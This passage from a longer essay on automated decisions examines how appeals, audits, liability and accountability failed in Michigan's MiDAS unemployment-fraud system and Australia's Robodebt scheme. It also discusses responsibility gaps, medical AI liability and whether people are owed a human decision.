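The Uber case leaves the question of safety open too. The EDPB's summary doesn't report how many of the suspended drivers had committed fraud, and the outcome of Uber's appeal won't show whether its software usually judged drivers correctly.

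## Appeal, redress and responsibility after the decision

When nobody reviews a decision in advance, the person it affects is often the first to examine it. An appeal is then a way to detect errors as well as a legal right. An organisation that relies on appeals in its safety case needs to know what share of errors appeals detect.

An appeal can replace the missing reviewer only if six things happen in order:

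1. **Notice.** The person learns about the decision.
2. **Reasons.** They learn enough to see what might be wrong with it.
3. **Challenge.** They object in time and in the right form.
4. **Reconsideration.** Somebody with authority looks at the facts afresh.
5. **Correction.** The organisation reverses the decision and undoes its effects.
6. **Repair.** The organisation finds the cause and corrects the other cases it affected.

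Losses at each step of an appeal compound. Suppose software wrongly refuses a group of people a benefit. If 70% of them read and understand the notice, 30% of those object in time, and caseworkers correct 80% of the refusals that reach them, appeals correct about 17% of the errors. Perfect caseworkers would raise that only to 21%, because most of the errors never reach them.

People may not appeal a wrong decision because the letter went to an old address, the sum is smaller than a day's lost wages, or they assume the computer must be right. People whom the software wrongly favoured have no reason to complain. A claimant who is overpaid may not notice, and a patient whose X-ray report misses a tumour won't know to object until it causes symptoms. Appeals can therefore add some evidence to a safety case for automated benefit refusals, but almost none to one for automated X-ray reports.

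### What platforms' appeal figures can show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to take several of these steps. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why it did so and whether software made the decision. It must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and software alone can't decide them. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse.

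Those figures are easy to misread. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are wrong. If 10% of the wronged users complain, and so do 1% of the users whose posts did break the rules, the platform receives 11,800 complaints. Reviewers who made no mistakes would uphold 2,000 of them. The platform would then have reversed 0.2% of its removals and upheld 17% of complaints, and neither figure is close to the real error rate of 2%. If the platform made its complaint form harder to find, it would reverse fewer removals even though the software had not improved.

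People who benefit from an error don't usually complain about it. The Act partly addresses this by also letting someone who reported a post complain when the platform leaves it up. There is seldom a second person like this when a benefit claim is wrongly approved or a scan is wrongly read as normal.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency offers an unusually good test of appeals because it later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decided by itself whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and describes how it worked.

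MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages employers had reported and sent claimants a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. It had no way to assess intent, which fraud requires, but it found claimants guilty of intentional fraud by default if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

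The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for repayment with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Many of the discrepancies were unreliable because the agency averaged wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging spreads her pay over all 13 weeks at $500 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim.

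For many people the process failed at the first step, when the agency tried to contact them. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS found her guilty because she hadn't answered. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire and notices went to a house she had left, and the state took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages.

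Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency, and Mendyk accepted that she should have updated her address and that she had misreported her wages by mistake. But people who no longer claim a benefit have little reason to check the agency's website, and MiDAS was designed to treat a failure to respond as proof of guilt. The notices also did not mention that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason.

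Even a prompt appeal didn't always protect people. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts how Grant Bauserman protested on time when the agency demanded $19,910. The agency still seized his tax refund, more than three months before it read his evidence and accepted that he had been eligible all along.

### Error rates with and without an investigator

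In August 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages in that source.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
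|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The higher figure of 93% often cited for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). Claimants whose cases were reversed could still owe money. According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so the error was usually in the accusation and the penalty rather than the overpayment.

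The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but the two groups may have differed from the start, and the figures leave out every accusation that an investigator dismissed. Suppose MiDAS passed investigators 1,000 accusations, 850 of them false, and they dismissed only false ones. To reduce the error rate among the remaining findings to 44%, they would have had to dismiss about 730, or 86% of the false accusations. Investigators could therefore have dismissed most of the false accusations and still left a high error rate, because so many of the accusations they received were false.

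Human reviewers could also have done little more than apply the same rules as the software. The court found that staff could decide fraud cases using MiDAS's decision rules, including the rule that treated a claimant's silence as guilt. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. An investigator who accepted the averaged figure would repeat the software's mistake, which makes this a common-cause failure. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, so a reviewer who had phoned the claimant before the decision might have prevented them.

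It isn't clear which cases a person handled. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the word "batch", which marks an automatic step, appeared beside changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The court called it curious that the witness hadn't addressed the word.

### How few of the errors appeals caught

Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have uncovered only about 10% of the wrongful findings, and the agency's later review found the rest.

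The appeals that people did make strongly suggested that the system was wrongly accusing people of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals. But this evidence emerged slowly. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, FOX 17 (2016) reported from a state audit. The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud decisions that August after staff said the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

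A small audit could have found the problem in the first month. If the agency had picked 50 findings made by the computer alone at random and telephoned the claimants, it would have had to reverse about 42 of them. Auditing for rare errors, such as a dangerous prescription renewal, takes thousands of reviews, but a few are enough to detect a system that is wrong most of the time, provided they include cases where nobody complained.

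Redress took much longer. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants had begun a class action in 2015, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement for a further $20 million seven years later. An earlier ruling had restricted the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, so those who had lost money before then could not share in the settlement. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the wait for the settlement at nearly nine years, during which some claimants went through bankruptcy.

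### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

In Michigan, the appeal process failed mainly because people didn't use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme decided whether people had received too much in benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly across the year. Hundreds of people appealed and won, but the scheme continued.

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Canberra Times reports that, according to a royal commission, the tribunal was not satisfied in 431 cases going back to 2016 that a debt calculated by averaging was accurate. It accepted averaging in 114 others. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled the method unlawful in March 2017 and four more times that year.

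Hearings at that level were private, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions. An appeal by the department would have led to a public hearing, but the department chose not to appeal. The people who won had their own cases corrected, but the department never repaired the system and went on averaging other people's incomes.

The scheme ended only in mid-2020. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews of people's income before 2017 and nearly 930,000 afterwards. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the royal commission's judgement, become apparent.

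The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed this missing connection in several recommendations. It recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish such rulings. It also recommended that the agency not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows collection. That rule would have kept Bauserman from losing his tax refund.

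Compensation for robodebt victims again came late. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, on top of about A$112 million that victims received in 2022. Garbutt-Young reports about 125,000 registered claimants in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the new settlement averages about A$3,800 per claimant.

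### Who answers for the decision

When a reviewer signs a report, an injured person has somebody to ask about it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines may leave nobody to answer for what they do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they understand it and can control it. If a machine learns its own rules, neither its makers nor its operators can predict how it will behave in a new case, so it seems unfair to blame any of them for the result.

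Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, add that AI widens the responsibility gap because developers struggle to show that an opaque component behaves safely or to say exactly where it will operate. They argue that people can't easily learn from a failure when they don't know who was responsible for it. They therefore reject the view that the gap has advantages because it spares individuals from unfair blame and the burden of deciding.

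Matthias's argument is convincing about single outputs but much less convincing about the decision to use a system. A hospital manager can't predict which tumours the software will miss, but can know that it misses some, roughly how many, and that nobody will check. The manager can fairly be asked to answer for accepting that. Ryan and colleagues call this answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can properly ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give.

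MiDAS shows that responsibility can disappear even when a system applies fixed rules written by people rather than machine learning. The agency controlled the rules, a company called FAST programmed them, and a consultancy called CSG managed the project. CSG had recommended averaging earnings where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good information. It had also recommended that an examiner review each decision, although an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. The agency's policy director testified to having advised against the rules for finding fraud. The agency's director, who had the final say, testified to being unaware of any "issues".

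Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The units that handled the cases afterwards had no duty to check them either. The collections staff pursued debts but had no part in deciding whether people owed them, and the bankruptcy unit had no procedure for testing whether a fraud finding was valid.

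In 2023 a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*). The four remaining plaintiffs had lost money only months or years after the notices and could have appealed first, and the court held that no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional in those circumstances. It did not decide whether they were constitutional. Claims against the two companies were still pending.

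In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission and found, almost six years after the scheme ended, that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct.

Ryan and colleagues want developers to work out who is responsible for what in advance and include the result in the safety case. They use a diagram to link each person, company and AI component to the decisions, actions and omissions it is responsible for. The diagram distinguishes having a duty, causing an outcome, being legally liable and being morally answerable. An AI component can cause harm but can't be answerable for it. A diagram of MiDAS would have clearly shown that nobody had the duty to check whether the people it accused were guilty.

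### The person nearest the machine

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". The human operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Ryan and colleagues use the related term "liability sink" for an operator, such as a doctor advised by software, who becomes liable for an output they didn't create and may not have understood well enough to correct.

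In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver had a duty to watch the road and failed in it. But Uber had given one person the task of staying alert while supervising a car that rarely needed help, which people do badly.

If there is no reviewer, at least no reviewer can be made a scapegoat for the system's errors. This is a reason to prefer full automation to token human review, provided that liability passes to somebody who can prevent or correct those errors.

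*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for keeping people responsible, neither of which requires a person to approve each decision. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that ought to matter to the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

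MiDAS clearly fails the tracking condition, because fraud differs from a mistake in intent and the software couldn't respond to intent. It also does badly on tracing. According to their own testimony, one official saw what was wrong with the rules but couldn't change them, and the official who could was unaware of any problem.

### Makers who accept liability and makers who disclaim it

Some makers of medical AI, including the maker of LumineticsCore, have agreed to accept the legal liability that a human reviewer would otherwise carry. *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines medical AI as autonomous if it makes clinical decisions without human oversight and its creator "assumes medical liability".

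Doctronic's terms of service, by contrast, disclaim liability, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out. A court might refuse to enforce the disclaimer, but a patient would have to sue to find out.

The difference affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose a change to the software would prevent ten serious injuries a year, each worth $500,000 in damages, and would cost $2 million. A maker that pays for its errors would save $3 million by making the change, while a maker with an effective disclaimer would lose $2 million and have little reason to make it unless it feared for its reputation or licence. Liability also gives the maker a reason to define operating limits carefully, since it will pay for mistakes on cases the software should have refused.

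But liability has the same main weakness as appeals, because the maker pays only when somebody discovers the harm, traces it to the software and makes a claim. A patient who loses some sight years after a false "normal" result may never connect the two. If only one in five injured patients claims, the change in this example saves the maker $1 million in damages but costs $2 million, so even a maker that has accepted liability has no financial reason to make the change. Regulators therefore still need to require testing and audits.

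### Justifying a system before its first decision

Appeals and lawsuits begin after the harm has occurred. Ben Green, whose survey found little evidence to support policies of human oversight, proposes putting the main safeguard before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to be able to review that justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

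In Michigan, the first stage would have required someone to ask how MiDAS could detect intent and how often its accusations were right. A trial on old cases would have answered the second question at little expense. In Australia, the government had already received a warning. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, as the minister responsible, told Parliament that the initial legal advice was that Robodebt didn't comply with the legislation.

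The second stage is less reliable. Robodebt had enthusiastic political support, and in December 2016 the minister then in charge warned benefit recipients on national television that "you may end up in prison". A legislature that shared this enthusiasm might well have approved the scheme. Approval can also become a formality, like the individual reviews that Green distrusts. Publishing the evidence would still help, because a court, a journalist or an opposition politician could test the agency's figures without waiting for thousands of people to appeal.

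### Whether some decisions are owed to a person by a person

All of these safeguards aim to reduce errors or correct them better. Some people would object to fully automated decisions even if the software were always right, because they think it would still treat people as files to sort. They believe that accusing someone of fraud, taking away their livelihood or sending them to prison means judging them, and that everyone is entitled to be judged by a person who can listen, be moved by what they hear and feel the seriousness of a mistake.

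In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq finds the case for such a right weak. Human decision-makers are often inaccurate and biased, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's. People can take part in an automated process by supplying evidence, and its designers can give reasons for its rules. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system designed to protect accuracy, equality, privacy and due process.

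Michigan's figures support part of Huq's case. Investigators were involved in thousands of claimants' cases, and the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in those cases. A claimant who could choose between that process and software that was wrong 1% of the time would be better off with the software.

But Huq's alternative requires a way to tell when a decision is right. A biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly. Whether Mendyk lied about her wages or made a mistake depends on what was in her mind, and the usual way to find out is to ask her, compare her answer with the evidence and decide whether to believe her. Developers could train software on past verdicts, but it would only learn whom earlier officials had believed. So when a decision depends on blame, accuracy is part of the reason to demand a person.

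The argument from dignity is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Few patients feel insulted when a machine reads their X-ray, and few drivers want to be consulted before automatic brakes engage. An accusation of fraud is different because it condemns a person as well as costing them money. It seems reasonable that an agency owes the accused a conversation with someone with the power to drop the charge before any penalty takes effect, even if they never answered a form.

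That would cost Michigan far more than sending a computer-generated letter, though perhaps less than years of refunds and litigation. Michigan now bars its agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. The law requires a person to take part in the decision, but an official could comply by checking the averaged wages without speaking to the claimant, and so repeat the earlier mistake.
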